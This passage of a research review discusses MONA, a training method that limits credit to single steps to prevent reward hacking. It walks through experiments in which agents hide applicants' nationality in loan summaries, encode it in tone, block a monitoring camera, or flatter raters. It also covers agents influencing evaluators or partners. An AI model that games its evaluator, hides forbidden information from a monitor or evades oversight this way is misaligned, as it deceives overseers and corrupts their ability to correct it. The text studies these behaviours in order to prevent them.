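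When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and its score was about as high as possible without the forbidden information. The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid them.

**Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get reward for pushing in both. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to do this, but one-step agents didn't. When trained with PPO, ordinary agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

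The camera result depends on very good approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already did the intended task. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan several steps ahead to perform well, although some planning lengths still gave good performance without hacking.

None of these overseers learned during training. The agents influenced their own later scores by changing the tests, the summary or the camera's view. This is close to influencing an evaluator, but it doesn't change the evaluator's standards. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ending credit prevents an agent from setting up a later reward, but only indirect evidence about evaluators that learn.

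### Approval that depends on results

MONA stops working if the approval depends on what happens next. In one version of the loan task, the approval for each summary depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The frozen copy couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, but it already responded to tone, so the hack came back when the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries.

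Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. Having them predict the action's value if the agent continues is nearly as safe and less restrictive. Handing the prediction to a market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and never mention that the method was forbidden. The approach that depends most on results, in which an overseer waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly, is ordinary reinforcement learning.

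This is a serious problem for an evaluator that learns, because evaluators usually learn from results. If a company retrained its overseer on which loan summaries had led to correct decisions, the overseer might come to approve of doubtful summaries for English applicants. Each agent would still get credit for only one step, but it would learn the hack from the retrained overseer's approval.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. The code-writing model could still copy the expected test answers into its program. A flattering reply that immediately gets a high rating is another single-step hack, so MONA would not have prevented that kind of flattery in GPT-4o.

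The researchers also accept that MONA will usually earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which an overseer would probably have rejected because it looked like a mistake to expert Go players, though it turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to monitor more closely first.

The main follow-up so far is small. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reran the simplest camera experiment and confirmed the PPO figures from the original team's released data, without repeating that training. It then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained to predict good behaviour and hacking. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

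That is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back.

### Whose learning may the agent influence?

All of these remedies remove the credit from which shaping agents learn to reciprocate. Against the naive partner in the running example, tit-for-tat beats constant defection only from the second episode on, after the partner has updated. If credit ends at each of the partner's updates, the agent gets no credit for that later gain and learns to defect.

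An agent that gives up reward now to get cooperation later fails Krueger and colleagues' test, but the same behaviour counts as a success in research on opponent shaping. The learning algorithm has no information about which the designer wants, so the designer has to specify whose learning the agent may influence.

A LOLA-style agent's gradient has one term for influence through the partner's update and another for influence through the evaluator's update, so the designer can simply delete the second. With a meta-game agent, there are no separate terms to delete. The designer could instead save a copy of the evaluator at the start of each trial and use it to score every episode, while the partner keeps learning. The agent would still get credit for teaching the partner to cooperate, but not for changing the evaluator's standards.

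An agent can also influence the evaluator indirectly, for example by teaching its partner to praise it to the evaluator. Deleting only the direct term would leave this path intact, so a path-specific objective cuts every path into the delicate part, including those through the rest of the world.

A saved copy of the evaluator has a different weakness if the live evaluator also trains the partner. The agent could influence the live evaluator so that it rewards the partner for being generous, then benefit from that generosity in a game that the saved copy scores. The agent would gain by influencing an evaluator even though the saved copy's standards never change. This breaks the privacy assumption, because the evaluator affects the partner's behaviour. Two agents that learn from the same reward model would have this problem, so a designer who wants to allow influence over the partner but not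 over the evaluator should probably give the agents separate evaluators.

Even influence between players isn't always welcome. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which two agents bid against each other several times, and each was willing to pay more in half of the auctions. They expected agents with credit across auctions to take turns winning at very low prices. That would count as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but here the seller would lose money. The agents tried it, sometimes signalling through the size of their opening bids, but with either training method they went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers called the test inconclusive and blamed their training set-up.

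### When the partner is also the evaluator

Partners and evaluators can't be separated when one person is both, such as a customer who negotiates with a company's assistant and then rates it. If the partner in the running example rates each round by its own payoff, the agent raises that rating by 3 by cooperating, whatever the partner does. An agent trained on immediate ratings therefore learns to cooperate even with a defector, which makes it exploitable, like an agent trained on the summed reward.

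Giving the agent credit for later ratings wouldn't reliably fix this. The agent could learn to make the customer a fairer negotiator or to lower the customer's expectations, and either might raise its score. Removing all credit for changing the customer prevents the manipulation but also removes the reason to reciprocate.

The most practical answer is to have a third party, instead of the partner, rate the negotiation, as long as the agent and the customer can't easily influence the third party. With MONA, an overseer could approve of withholding cooperation after a defection, so the agent would learn to reciprocate without getting credit for changing the partner. But the overseer's understanding of the game would limit how well the agent reciprocated. If the overseer revised its approval based on which responses had made customers concede, it would again reward the agent for its influence,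 but with a delay of one update.

Some jobs don't allow this separation. A tutor is supposed to change the student, and the student's opinion of the lessons is useful evidence. The designer has to separate what the tutor may change in the student, such as knowledge of algebra, from what it may not, such as standards for a good lesson. The two are connected, because a student who understands more will also judge lessons differently. A path-specific objective can enforce the division but can't determine where it should be.
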